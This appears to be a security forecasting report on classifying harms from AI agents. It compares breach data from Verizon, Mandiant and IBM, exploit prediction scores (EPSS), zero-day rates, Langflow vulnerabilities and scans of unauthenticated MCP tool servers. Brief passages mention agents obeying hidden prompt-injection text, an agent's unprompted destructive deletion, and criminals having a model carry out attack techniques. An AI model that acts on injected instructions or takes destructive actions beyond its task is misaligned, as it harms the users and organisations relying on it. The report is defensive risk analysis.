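Verizon's summaries of these shares are not fully consistent. One passage in the 2026 report puts Miscellaneous Errors at nearly 9%, and another ranks social engineering third among the patterns at 16%, although the cover ranks it second at 17%. The published counts support the cover in both cases, with 1,750 error breaches making up 7.7% of the total and 3,814 social-engineering breaches making up 16.9%. Figures for a past year can also change between editions. The cover of Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2025) puts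 basic web application attacks at 12% for 2025, while the 2026 cover puts them at 18% for the same year. Forecasters whose predictions will be scored against such figures should specify which edition counts.

Similarly, a change in the published mix of agent failures would be weak evidence that the actual mix had changed. If a regulator began requiring companies to report destructive mistakes by agents, the recorded share of unprompted harmful actions would rise sharply even if such actions had not become more common.

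### Why Mandiant and IBM get different answers

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, bases its annual report on its own investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours in 2025. In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), exploits account for the largest share of intrusions at 32%, followed by voice phishing at 11% and prior compromise at 10%. Email phishing accounts for only 6%.

The two firms' figures for exploits are almost identical, and Mandiant is not on Verizon's list of contributors, so this is some confirmation that exploited flaws were the most common way in. The figures aren't fully independent, because a flaw in one popular product can produce hundreds of breaches, and both firms would have seen victims of the same large campaigns.

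Their figures for deception are harder to compare. Verizon puts phishing at 16% and pretexting at 6%, whereas Mandiant counts voice phishing and email phishing separately. Mandiant also uses the category "prior compromise" for intrusions in which one group hands its access to another. This category accounts for 10% of cases overall and 30% of ransomware cases. Some of these cases could also count as deception, because the first group may have got in through a malicious advertisement or a fake verification page.

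IBM's 2026 survey of 602 breached organisations, designed mainly to estimate the cost of breaches, found that phishing was the most common cause. The survey counts each organisation once and depends on what that organisation's staff believe happened. Staff can easily identify a colleague who clicked on a bad link, but they may never establish that an attacker came in through an unpatched gateway. The sample is also small. Even if it is random, a cause reported by 15% of respondents has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so a narrow lead could disappear in another sample.

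Rankings also depend on how finely each list divides its categories. If a list counts phishing as one category but splits technical causes into several, phishing can rank first with a modest share. None of the three sources is simply wrong, but for a forecast about agents, Verizon's and Mandiant's figures on how attackers got in deserve more weight than IBM's, because more of their cases come from people who examined the evidence.

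Mandiant's full report also gives separate figures for intrusions into cloud systems, where the ranking of causes is very different. Voice phishing leads with 23%, and exploits account for only 6%. This difference within one firm's caseload is much larger than any between the three organisations' figures.

### From breach categories to failure classes

Using any of these shares in the forecast requires matching them to the six failure classes, and few of them match well. The percentages below are Verizon's.

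| Breach category | Nearest failure class | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability (31% of first steps) | Software flaw | Good only if the flaw is in software that runs or connects the agent |
| Credential abuse (13% of first steps, 39% at any stage) | Access and configuration failure | Good |
| Misconfiguration | Access and configuration failure | Partial, since some cases involve no attacker |
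| Third-party involvement (48% of breaches) | Supply-chain compromise | Poor |
| Privilege misuse (3% of breaches) | Deliberate misuse | Poor, since it covers only insiders |
| Misdelivery and publishing mistakes | Unprompted harmful action | Poor, since people made the mistakes |
| Phishing (16%) and pretexting (6%) | Instruction hijacking | An analogy only |

The first two rows allow a rough comparison. Counting only first steps, software flaws account for 31 of every 44 breaches in the two categories, or 70%. But many phishing and pretexting attacks are attempts to obtain a login. If all of them obtained logins that the attackers then used to control agents, they would belong under access and configuration failure. That class would rise from 13 to 35, and the share for software flaws would fall to 47%. The true share on Verizon's data should lie between 47% and 70%, before any reduction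 for flaws in software unrelated to agents.

Verizon's figure for third-party involvement covers much more than supply-chain compromise, so it is a poor base rate for that kind of failure. It includes breaches that began with an ordinary flaw in a vendor's product, which already appear under exploited vulnerabilities, and break-ins at companies that store a victim's data or connect to its network. Tampered components are only part of one of these groups, and Verizon gives no separate figure for them. In the 2025 campaign involving Salesloft Drift, an application that plugs into the sales software Salesforce, attackers stole the tokens that Drift used and then took customers' data from Salesforce. If an agent had held those tokens, the leaked credential would make this an access and configuration failure, even though the weakness was at a supplier.

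Instruction hijacking has no real counterpart in breach reports. Phishing and prompt injection both work by getting a trusted party to follow an attacker's message, but the social actions in VERIS target people. Verizon's median click rate for simulated phishing emails, 1.4%, can't be used to estimate how often a model follows hidden instructions. Thousands of copies of an agent may also share the same weakness, whereas a person who falls for one email may be suspicious of the next.

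Deliberate misuse of agents is mostly counted under other categories, because when a criminal uses an agent to break into companies, Verizon records the method of entry and not the tool. Verizon did examine data on 793 malicious users that Anthropic had taken action against. The median user had sought help with about 15 known attack techniques, sometimes by having the model carry them out as an agent. However, Anthropic rated fewer than 1% of these users as high or critical risks. The figures also cover only what users attempted on the platform, so they don't measure victims' losses.

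When an AI agent takes harmful action unprompted, VERIS has no category for the agent as the responsible party, only external, internal and partner. One analyst might well code the agent's mistake as an error by the employee who deployed it, and another as an error by its developer. Because of this ambiguity, and because the dataset contains almost no accidental destruction, Verizon's 8% for errors should not be used as a base rate for agents' own mistakes.

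### Whether cloud intrusions are a closer match

The choice between the figures for all breaches and those for cloud intrusions matters because they differ widely on exploits (32% and 6%). One argument for the cloud figures is that many agents divide responsibility the way cloud services do. A company that rents a cloud service usually leaves the provider to fix flaws in it but still decides who can log in and what each account can do, so attackers go after the accounts. Similarly, a sales agent that runs on a vendor's servers and connects to a customer's mailbox has no software for the customer to patch, but it does have tokens that someone can steal.

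Mandiant's investigators have seen attackers collect this kind of token. Kutscher describes groups that break into software vendors, take long-lived tokens and hard-coded keys, and use them to enter the systems of the vendors' customers. Verizon also expects attackers to use service and machine accounts if agents become common, and recommends paying special attention to those accounts.

One reason to doubt the match is that many agents are not cloud services in this sense. OpenClaw, for example, runs on its users' own machines, so they have to patch flaws such as its one-click error themselves, as with any other program.

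The figure for exploits may also be low because the large cloud providers have had years to find and fix flaws in their services. Companies selling new agent products and connectors have had much less time. Customers who run their own software in the cloud are also still exposed to flaws in that software. In December 2025, attackers widely exploited a flaw in React Server Components, which developers use to build web applications, and installed backdoors on cloud systems.

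Voice phishing is the most common cause of cloud breaches because help-desk staff can be talked into resetting a password. The same trick threatens an agent only if the stolen account controls the agent or holds its access tokens. An agent with its own account and narrow permissions would be much less exposed.

The better approach is to divide agents by where they run. For agents that a vendor hosts, the cloud figures are the closer reference class. If voice phishing is the only kind of stolen login counted, software flaws account for about 21% of break-ins in the two classes. That is an upper limit, because counting other kinds would lower the share. For agents that people install and maintain themselves, Verizon's 47% to 70% is a more sensible starting point. If break-ins were split equally between hosted and self-installed agents, software flaws would account for between a third and just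 under half of them, and access and configuration failures for the rest. No public source measures the real split, so a forecaster has to assume one and state it.

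## What exploit prediction says about flaws in agent software

The breach-based estimate for software flaws comes from attacks on ordinary systems. A more direct approach is to count the published flaws in agent software and estimate how many attackers will use. Attackers ignore most published flaws, so the result depends heavily on the estimated probability that each one will be used.

### How the scoring system works

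The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers somewhere will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) publishes the scores, which come out of a repeating process:

1. The developers collect facts about every published CVE. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, list the vendor, the age of the flaw, keywords in its description, its severity ratings, mentions online and any public exploit code.
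2. They collect evidence of attacks from decoy machines, detection rules and analysts' reports.
3. A machine-learning model is fitted to past data, so that it picks up which combinations of facts tended to precede attacks.
4. A calibration step turns the model's raw output into a probability. If it works, about one in ten of the flaws scored at 0.1 will come under attack within 30 days.
5. The model scores every flaw again each day, because new exploit code or new attacks can change the odds overnight.

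The score does not account for any one organisation's defences or for how much damage an attack would do. It also reflects gaps in the attack data. Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya (2026), in *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization*, point out that this data probably over-represents attacks that arrive over a network, which are easier to detect. Attacks on an exposed agent server are therefore likely to be better represented than attacks in which a coding agent opens a malicious file on someone's laptop.

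### Coverage and efficiency

Defenders use the scores to decide which flaws to fix first. Two measures describe how well a selection worked:

coverage = exploited flaws selected ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws selected ÷ all flaws selected

Suppose attackers exploit 20 of 1,000 flaws. A defender fixes the 32 with the highest scores, which include 16 of the 20. Coverage is 16 ÷ 20, or 80%, and efficiency is 16 ÷ 32, or 50%. Fixing all 1,000 would raise coverage to 100% but cut efficiency to 2%.

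The research firm Cyentia measured the same 80% and 50% for version 3 of EPSS, with a cutoff score of 0.1. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* also compares EPSS with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. Fixing every flaw that CVSS rated 9 or higher covered 37% of exploited flaws, while using EPSS to choose which flaws to fix covered 93% for the same amount of work.

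Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. In its announcement, *EPSS V5 Is Here*, Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, grades each version on how well it ranks exploited flaws above the rest. A perfect ranking would get 1.0 and a random one about 0.025. On data for 4 May 2026, version 4 got 0.514 and version 5 got 0.633. The company attributes the gain to better modelling, better calibration and a better classifier for published exploit code. Version 5 also uses a form of Akhoundali and colleagues' measure of how popular an exploit is on GitHub.

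These grades appear to be a standard measure that averages efficiency over all levels of coverage. They are not percentages of correct predictions. On that measure, a random ranking gets a grade equal to the share of flaws that were exploited. If this is the measure used, about 2.5% of the scored flaws were exploited during the test period.

### Whether the scores give advance warning

Koscinski and colleagues tested whether EPSS scores rose before CISA added a flaw to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. Fewer than 20% of the listed flaws had scored above 0.5 before they were listed, and the researchers concluded that EPSS rarely predicts exploitation.

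*Ties at the Top* (Martinuz and Ceravolo, 2026) notes that a flaw's listing date is not the date it was first exploited. This makes the 20% hard to interpret, but it does not always excuse EPSS. If attacks began before anyone published the flaw, no score could have given a warning, so it is unfair to count the flaw as a miss. If attacks began after publication and CISA was slow to list the flaw, the score had extra time to rise and still stayed below 0.5. The test also used monthly snapshots of the scores, which can miss a flaw that goes from publication to listing in a week or two.

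A better reply is that 0.5 is a very high threshold for a rare event. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw that scored only 0.035 a week after publication, but that put it in the top 5% of the flaws they compared. Its score reached 0.638 by day 30, and CISA listed it about seven weeks later. A defender who worked through the flaws from highest score to lowest would have reached this one early, while its estimated chance of exploitation was still under 4%.

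Their own test compares EPSS with CVSS when a defender can examine only 5% of new flaws. They reconstructed both scores as they stood 30 days after publication, dropped the flaws CISA had already listed, and counted how many of the flaws each method selected were listed by CISA over the next 180 days.

| | Flaws published 17 March to 31 December 2025 | Flaws published January to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
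| Flaws compared | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Picks allowed per method | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws CISA later listed | 40 | 11 |
| Found by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Found by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Expected from random picks | 2 | 0.6 |

CVSS scores have only one decimal place, so thousands of flaws tie. In the 2025 group, 1,678 of the 1,919 CVSS picks came from a block of flaws tied at 9.8 and were chosen by order of publication. With the best possible choice from that block, CVSS would still have found only 9 of the 40, so EPSS would have led in 2025 however the ties were broken. For early 2026, different choices among the tied flaws could have given CVSS anywhere from 1 to 5 of the 11 cases, and 11 is too few to support a firm conclusion.

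In the 2025 group, EPSS had a coverage of 40% and an efficiency of 0.8%, far below Cyentia's 80% and 50%. The tests differ in ways that would produce a large gap. Martinuz and Ceravolo removed the flaws that CISA listed in the first month, which are probably the easiest to spot. They also counted only CISA listings, which are much rarer than attacks, and followed each flaw for six months, although EPSS predicts only 30 days ahead. They used only version 4 scores, so version 5 might do better. Still, more than half of the flaws that CISA later listed were in neither method's selection.

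### Two base rates for exploitation

Forecasting from a count of flaws also requires a base rate of exploitation. Cyentia found that about 6% of published flaws had ever shown signs of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) gives a ratio of 1.4% for the first half of 2026. Garrity divided the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its own list of exploited vulnerabilities in those six months by the number of CVEs published in the same period, which must have been about 35,000.

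VulnCheck's figure for all years is also about 1.4%, so the gap probably isn't due to comparing a figure for all years with one for six months. Akhoundali and colleagues counted 4,599 flaws on VulnCheck's list in February 2026, out of 332,207 CVEs. The six-month figure also includes older flaws. The full version of the report, VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), shows that 148 of the 495 were more than a year old when evidence of exploitation appeared.

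Most of the gap probably comes from differences in what counts as exploitation. Cyentia's 6% amounts to about 14,000 flaws, three times as many as VulnCheck's entire list. Cyentia's study used 8.6 million observations of exploitation activity from a worldwide network of contributors, which can pick up attempts that nobody writes about. VulnCheck's list depends on someone reporting exploitation. CISA's list is narrower still, with 1,513 entries in February 2026, or about 0.5% of all CVEs.

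The 1.4% figure is the better starting point for forecasting harm, because a reported attack is closer to a real loss than a sensor detection is. That ratio may change, however. It peaked at 2.7% in the second half of 2023. In the first half of 2026, the number of newly exploited flaws grew by 10% compared with the previous six months, while the number of new CVEs grew by 45%, so the ratio fell. Garrity cautions that exploitation often comes months or years after publication and could still catch up.

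A later count suggests that exploitation is growing faster than it was in the spring. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found 324 additions to CISA's list between January and 27 November, 45% more than the 224 it counted for 2025. Some of that increase could reflect changes in how CISA works rather than in what attackers do, since CISA's staff decide what to list.

### Flaws discovered by AI

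Warnings that AI systems now find flaws faster than people can fix them have accompanied much of the growth in CVEs. Garrity combined two collections of flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery, checked them against VulnCheck's list, and found that attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061, or 1.3%. Anthropic had reported more than 23,000 findings from its Project Glasswing. Garrity could trace 126 of them to published CVEs and one to an attack.

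He concludes that flaws found by AI are no more likely to be exploited than others. The data fits that, but only 14 of the 1,061 AI-found flaws were exploited, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8% to 2.2%. Many of these flaws are recent, so the number exploited will probably rise. The data also leaves out any flaws that attackers found with AI and kept secret, so it is weak evidence of how attackers use AI.

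Forecasters should not assume that an AI-driven surge in CVEs for agent products means an equal surge in attacks. There is no good reason yet to give AI-discovered flaws their own base rate of exploitation.

### A thousand new flaws in agent software

At a rate of 1.4%, about 14 of a thousand new flaws in agent software would be exploited. If each flaw had the same independent chance of being exploited, the number would usually fall between 7 and 22.

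The exploitation rate for AI products may be higher than average. VulnCheck recorded 28 exploited flaws in AI systems in the first half of 2026, about 6% of all the exploited flaws it added in that period. The security company Expel tracks more than 1,250 CVEs from 50 AI vendors. If the two companies covered the same products, those 28 flaws would be 2.2% of Expel's total, from only six months of additions. Both counts include products that are not agents, such as model-building tools. Expel reports evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of AI flaws, but that figure is too high for this purpose because Expel counts demonstration code and EPSS scores as evidence.

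Once attackers have learned how a product works and where to find exposed copies of it, exploiting the next flaw in that product takes less effort, so their choices of flaws aren't independent. Suppose that 100 of the thousand flaws are in one popular product and attackers exploit 9 of them, but only 5 of the other 900. The total is still 14, but the rate is 9% in the popular product and 0.6% everywhere else.

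The number of CVEs in a product is a poor guide to whether attackers will target it. Expel tracks 161 flaws in n8n, a tool for automating workflows, 121 in the agent builder Langflow and 102 in OpenClaw. Langflow's two highest EPSS scores are close to 100%, while OpenClaw's highest is 8%. Even so, VulnCheck lists OpenClaw among the AI products that attackers exploited in the first half of the year, so its low score doesn't mean it is safe.

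### The Langflow series

Langflow is an open-source tool, now owned by IBM, that lets people build agents by connecting blocks on a screen. Six of its flaws were on CISA's list as of 30 October 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). CISA first warned of attacks on one of them in May 2025. The other five appear to have been added in 2026, because Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* (2026) mentions only that one earlier case when describing the next listing, in March 2026. Another was added in July, according to ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Four Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities in Adobe ColdFusion, Joomla, and Langflow* (2026), and one more on 4 August.

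The March flaw, CVE-2026-33017, let anyone who could reach a Langflow server run code on it with a single web request. The project published its advisory on 17 March. Attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later and running exploit scripts within 21 hours. After 24 hours, they began collecting settings files and databases. No exploit code was public at the time, so they probably worked out the method from the advisory. CISA listed the flaw on 25 March.

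EPSS uses public exploit code as one of its inputs, but attackers exploited this flaw before any such code was public. Expel later recorded a score of 99.84% for the flaw, but a defender who waited for the score to rise could have acted too late.

Attacks on another Langflow flaw, CVE-2026-33497, took much longer to be detected. Its advisory came out on 20 March with a working one-line exploit, but the security company CrowdSec first saw an attempt on 19 August. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) counts 275 internet addresses that sent matching requests by the end of that month. CrowdSec had only begun looking for this attack on 3 August, so it could have missed earlier attempts. The training data for EPSS has the same weakness, because it omits attacks that no sensor recognises.

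CISA's list also misses some exploited flaws. CVE-2026-33497 was not on it in late August, and CVE-2026-5027 was still missing a week after attacks on it were first reported in June. At the time, The Stack (2026) called CVE-2026-5027 the third Langflow flaw exploited that year. Arghire (2026) reported in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* that attackers were using another, CVE-2026-0768, by 1 September.

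The harm this caused is much less clear. On decoy servers run by VulnCheck, attackers stole credentials, installed cryptocurrency-mining software and tried to move on to other machines. The Stack reports that attackers breached Langflow installations through two of the flaws, but gives no estimate of losses. CrowdSec's figures count attempts, and it says it cannot confirm that any succeeded. About 7,000 Langflow servers were exposed to the internet in June, so there were probably real victims, but none of these sources counts them.

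Langflow's record is still useful for prediction. In late October, IBM disclosed 33 more flaws in it over two days. At the general exploitation rate of 1.4%, the expected number exploited is about 0.5. CISA has listed six of the 121 flaws that Expel tracks, a rate of 5%, which would give one or two. The higher figure is more credible, as long as Langflow remains popular and easy to find online.

Attackers also target AI software other than Langflow. In September 2026, CISA added seven flaws to its catalog of exploited vulnerabilities, including one in LiteLLM, a gateway that connects software to many different AI models (eSecurity Planet, *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure*, 2026).

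### Failures with no score

EPSS scores only flaws that have a CVE number, and most of the ways agents cause harm don't have one. The clearest example is misconfiguration. Up to version 1.12.8, Langflow came with automatic login switched on, which gave every visitor full control without a password. An attacker who uses that setting on an exposed server doesn't need a programming error, so the break-in is an access and configuration failure that EPSS can't rank. Expel believes that turning the setting off and requiring a login would have closed the gaps behind three of the six Langflow flaws it examined. Poor access settings were therefore an important enabling condition even in the best-documented series of software flaws in agent products.

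Prompt injection sometimes gets a CVE number, usually when it relies on a specific defect that the vendor can patch. Expel tracks 50 CVEs in Anthropic's Claude products and considers prompt injection the most severe kind of exploitation there. But when an agent obeys hidden text while all its software works as designed, there is often no faulty version to identify and no CVE number. An agent's own mistakes, such as the Replit deletion, are even further outside what EPSS predicts, because nobody exploits a vulnerability.

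The catalogue also contains entries that do not belong under software flaws, so a forecaster who counted every exploited CVE as a software flaw would misclassify some incidents. For example, one of the highest-scoring CVEs that Expel lists for LiteLLM concerns malicious code planted in Trivy, a security scanner. Under the trigger rule, that is a supply-chain compromise.

EPSS therefore ranks flaws mostly within one failure class and cannot show how much of the total harm that class causes. If agents made twice as many destructive mistakes next year and attackers behaved as before, every EPSS score could stay the same while the share of harm from software flaws fell.

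The number of exploited flaws is also a weak guide to how much harm this class of failure causes. Cyentia found that half of all exploited flaws never show up in more than 0.02% of organisations, and that fewer than 5% reach more than 10% of organisations. If agent software follows the same pattern, an average of fewer than one in 14 exploited flaws would spread that widely. The total loss in a given year could depend more on whether such a flaw appears than on whether attackers exploit 10 flaws or 20.

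## Misconfiguration compared with zero-day flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives no warning of zero-days and can't score most misconfigurations, so a forecast needs other evidence on both. Zero-days count as software flaws, while misconfigurations count as access and configuration failures, so their relative importance affects how a forecast divides break-ins between those two classes.

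The usual figures for misconfiguration and zero-day flaws measure different things. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found no authentication on 40.55% of the agent tool servers they scanned. That figure measures how common the weakness is, not how often attackers use it. Garrity found that attackers had exploited 23% of newly listed flaws by the day of publication, which measures how early attacks begin. Neither figure gives a share of harmful incidents, so the larger number doesn't mean that missing logins do more damage.

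### How many exploited flaws are zero-days

Google counted 90 zero-days for 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Charrier and colleagues report that 43 of the 90 were in products made for businesses, including 21 in security and networking equipment. The other 47 were in products for end users, mostly operating systems. The count includes only zero-days detected and disclosed by the end of the year. It probably misses some in devices such as routers, which often can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders.

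VulnCheck uses a broader measure, which counts flaws attacked on or before the day their CVE was published. In its *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026), 256 of the 884 flaws first known to be exploited in 2025 (29%) met this definition. The share was 23% (116 of 495) in the first half of 2026 and close to 24% in 2024, so 2025 looks more like an unusually high year than the start of a trend.

VulnCheck's count of 256 is nearly three times Google's 90, mainly because the two use different cutoffs. Google counts flaws exploited before a patch was released, while VulnCheck counts those exploited on or before the day their CVE was published. VulnCheck warns that not all same-day cases are zero-days. A vendor may release a fix long before anyone requests a CVE, and if someone then creates one because they have noticed attacks, VulnCheck still counts the flaw as exploited by publication. VulnCheck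 itself published the CVEs for 81 of the 884 flaws.

Both sets of figures mostly describe software unrelated to agents. AI products account for 14 of the exploited flaws VulnCheck counted in 2025 and 28 in the first half of 2026. Firewalls, remote-access gateways and website plugins account for far more.

### Minus seven days and 80 days

Two widely quoted figures for how quickly attackers exploit flaws seem to contradict each other. According to Kutscher, Mandiant's estimate of the mean time to exploit a flaw fell to minus seven days in 2025, meaning that attacks began on average a week before the patch. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* (2026) gives earlier values of 63 days for 2018 and minus one day for 2024. Garrity, however, reports 80 days from publication to exploitation for the first half of 2026, down from 120 in 2025.

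Garrity's 80 days is a median, and his breakdown of the 495 flaws confirms it. Attackers had exploited 191 of them within 31 days of publication and 347 within a year, so the middle flaw falls between 32 and 365 days. The mean would be much higher, about 268 days even if every flaw were at the low end of its range and those exploited by publication counted as zero.

A mean and a median can differ this much even for the same flaws. Suppose attackers exploited one flaw 500 days before its patch and four others 40, 80, 145 and 200 days after theirs. The median is 80 days and the mean is minus 7 days. The mean can therefore be negative even when most of the flaws aren't zero-days, since only one of these five was.

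The choice of average can't fully explain the gap, though, because switching VulnCheck's figure to a mean would widen it. Mandiant is probably averaging a different set of flaws. If its set had as many late cases as VulnCheck's, the mean could be minus seven days only if attackers had exploited some of the other flaws years before the patch. Mandiant also measures from the patch, while VulnCheck measures from publication of the CVE.

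Other averages also depend on the choice of list. Rapid7 (2026) reports a median of 5.0 days between a flaw's publication and its addition to CISA's list, much shorter than VulnCheck's figure. Forecasters should check which flaws any of these averages covers before using it to estimate how long an agent's owner has to install a fix. Attackers used the Langflow flaw within a day of its advisory, and for an owner who takes a week to patch, such a flaw is nearly as bad as a zero-day.

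### What share of breaches begin with a zero-day

No source measures this directly, but two published figures allow a rough estimate:

share of breaches that begin with a zero-day ≈ share that begin with an exploited flaw × share of exploited flaws that are zero-days

Verizon reports that 31% of breaches begin with an exploited flaw. Multiplying that by VulnCheck's 23% gives about 7%, and multiplying it by 29% gives about 9%. By this estimate, more than two-thirds of breaches that begin with an exploited flaw involve one that was already public.

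Verizon counts breaches while VulnCheck counts flaws, so multiplying their figures is valid only if the average zero-day leads to as many breaches as the average exploited flaw of any other kind. But a zero-day may affect anything from a single phone to thousands of organisations.

There is good evidence that 7% to 9% could be too low. According to Help Net Security, the three flaws that Mandiant's investigators saw exploited most often in 2025 all began as zero-days in business software from SAP, Oracle and Microsoft. In the Oracle campaign, attackers were using at least one flaw by 9 August, weeks before a patch. In late September they began emailing executives at numerous organisations, claiming to have stolen the organisations' data. Criminals who want many victims may also rely on zero-days more than other attackers do. VulnCheck (2026) reports that 56.4% of the 2025 CVEs linked to ransomware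 were first discovered through zero-day attacks.

Other evidence suggests that the estimate is too high. Charrier and colleagues attributed more of the 2025 zero-days to commercial surveillance companies and their customers than to any government's traditional spy groups, and only nine to groups seeking money. Surveillance customers often want access to particular people's phones, which adds few breaches to a dataset like Verizon's. A zero-day flaw can also remain useful to attackers after the patch comes out. At least two groups exploited the Microsoft flaw before the patch, and three more did so afterward. The later victims could have avoided the attack by patching, so they shouldn't count as victims of a zero-day. VulnCheck's loose cutoff inflates the estimate too. If Google's count of 90 zero-days were the right one to compare with VulnCheck's 884 exploited flaws, zero-days would make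 up 10% of exploited flaws and account for about 3% of breaches.

Zero-days' share of breaches depends heavily on how many victims each one has. If a quarter of exploited flaws are zero-days, and each causes three times as many breaches as another exploited flaw, zero-days account for half of the breaches that begin with a flaw, or about 16% of all breaches. If each instead causes a third as many, the figures are 10% and about 3%. The evidence doesn't clearly favour either direction, so 7% to 9% of all breaches is a reasonable central estimate, as long as the forecast allows for a range of 3% to 16%.

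This estimate covers ordinary breaches, and the SAP, Oracle and Microsoft flaws were not in software that runs or connects agents. Without a separate count of breaches through agent software, a forecaster has to assume that zero-days make up a similar fraction of attacks on it. That may overstate their share, because much of this software is new and exposed, and attackers have less reason to use a secret flaw where a published one still works.

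### Scans of agent tool servers

The best evidence on misconfigured agents comes from scans of servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard for connecting models to tools. An MCP server offers an agent functions such as searching a database or running a command. Some servers run on the user's computer, while others accept requests over the internet. The first version of the standard, released in November 2024, did not require remote servers to authenticate anyone. If a server has no login, a stranger can call its tools without going through an agent.

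Three research papers have measured the problem: *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), *Exposed by Design* (2026) and the paper by Zhou and colleagues. Security companies ran two other scans. Censys, which sells data about internet-facing systems, published *MCP Servers on the Internet* (2026), and Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports a scan by his employer, Knostic. Both companies stand to gain if customers worry about exposed servers.

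| Scan | Servers examined | Main result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 7,973 | 40.55% had no authentication | Whether strangers can use the tools |
| *Same Name, Different Server* | 14,353 | 6.83% had unprotected network access | Unsafe settings, after correction for false alarms |
| *Exposed by Design* | 414 | 91.8% lacked OAuth | Absence of one login system |
| Censys | 12,520 | 5.5% offered control of the system | What a server advertises |
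| Goldberg | 119 | 100% listed their tools to anyone | Whether strangers can see the tools |

The results range from 5.5% to 100% because the scans measured different things in different populations. *Same Name, Different Server* includes many servers with no remote address, which strangers can't reach over the internet. Its scanner looked for settings such as disabled authentication or permission for any website to send requests. It flagged nearly one server in ten, but only 71% of those alarms were correct, so the table gives a lower figure. Among servers using an outdated connection method, 44.2% had a serious problem of some kind, compared with 9.3% of those with no remote address.

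The 91.8% figure in *Exposed by Design* is the easiest to misread, because a server without OAuth may still require a secret key. OAuth lets a user log in and grant a program limited access to an account. In the scan by Zhou and colleagues, 29% of servers used fixed tokens or keys. Counting those as unprotected because they lacked OAuth would raise the unprotected share from 40.55% to about 70%.

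The figure from Zhou and colleagues is the best of the five for estimating how many reachable servers lack a login. They took candidate servers from two search engines for internet-connected devices, sent each one the protocol's opening message, and kept those that replied correctly. Two researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand and found one false positive.

Even so, an open server may contain nothing worth stealing. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations. One, however, was a company's internal customer database, which gave anyone who connected access to more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. They don't say how many servers they examined, so this case can't be used to estimate how common such exposures are. It shows that serious exposures exist, but not that they have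 caused harm, because Zhou and colleagues found and reported this one before any known theft.

Censys's findings call for similar caution. It found about 90 servers advertising tools with names such as "run_command", which would let a stranger control the machine without exploiting a flaw. But Censys never ran the tools, so it doesn't know how many worked. One server appeared to be leaking a company's production database settings and API keys, but Censys concluded it was most likely a decoy or a deliberate test.

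Many of these servers also don't last long. Of the 640 servers that *Exposed by Design* confirmed were in production use, 41.6% disappeared within three days, between two of its scans. The paper interprets this as a sign that people deploy servers quickly without a security review, but it could also mean that many were short-lived experiments. Either way, a server online for two days gives attackers less time than one that stays up for a year, and a single-day scan counts both equally.

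Requiring a login doesn't always solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers with OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one. The most common kind, affecting 96.6%, involved a feature that lets any program register itself with the server automatically. An attacker can register a program, send a victim a login link that returns the result to an address the attacker controls, and use that result to get into the victim's account. The 119 are not a fair sample, because the best-protected servers were the least likely to be tested. The researchers started with 2,428 OAuth servers, kept those that allowed automatic registration, and then excluded 316 that they couldn't test because of strict company access rules.

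These login flaws are harder to classify. The trigger is a software flaw if a programming error lets an attacker past a login that the owner has switched on, and an access and configuration failure if the owner never set up a login. A CVE number doesn't show which category applies, because the open customer database received one even though its problem was a missing login. Some of Google's zero-days let attackers bypass a login, and they still count as software flaws.

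### Evidence that misconfigurations start incidents

Estimating harm from the number of exposed servers is harder for misconfigurations than for zero-days. Most misconfigurations have no CVE number, so no count comparable to VulnCheck's 884 exists for them. A forecaster who knows that 40% of reachable servers have no login still needs to know how many of those servers attackers find and use, and how many of the ones they use contain anything valuable.

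In IBM's 2026 survey of breached organisations, 27% of those that reported an attack on their AI models or applications reported a cloud misconfiguration affecting their AI systems, according to Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026). Cloud misconfiguration tied with compromised applications, interfaces and plug-ins as the most common type of incident. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) likewise attributes many AI-related breaches to weaknesses in the surrounding systems rather than in a particular model.

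This is some evidence that misconfigurations matter in real incidents, and it is more useful than a scan because every respondent had suffered a breach. But 27% of that group is only about 34 organisations, and the AI models and applications include many that aren't agents. The equivalent question in IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) allowed more than one answer. If the 2026 question did too, the 27% isn't a share of triggers, because a company could report both a prompt injection and a misconfiguration for the same breach.

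Misconfigurations also help attackers who are already inside a system. Help Net Security describes breaches in which intruders used badly configured certificate settings to create administrator accounts that didn't need multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). The settings made those breaches much worse, but the intruders had got in some other way, so the settings count as an enabling condition in this forecast.

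### What IBM's 92% implies

IBM's most quoted finding about AI and breaches is that 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls. That figure alone doesn't show that weak controls caused the breaches, because other organisations may lack them just as often. IBM also found that only 40% of all organisations surveyed used access controls on AI models and data, so lacking them was common even among organisations whose breaches had nothing to do with AI.

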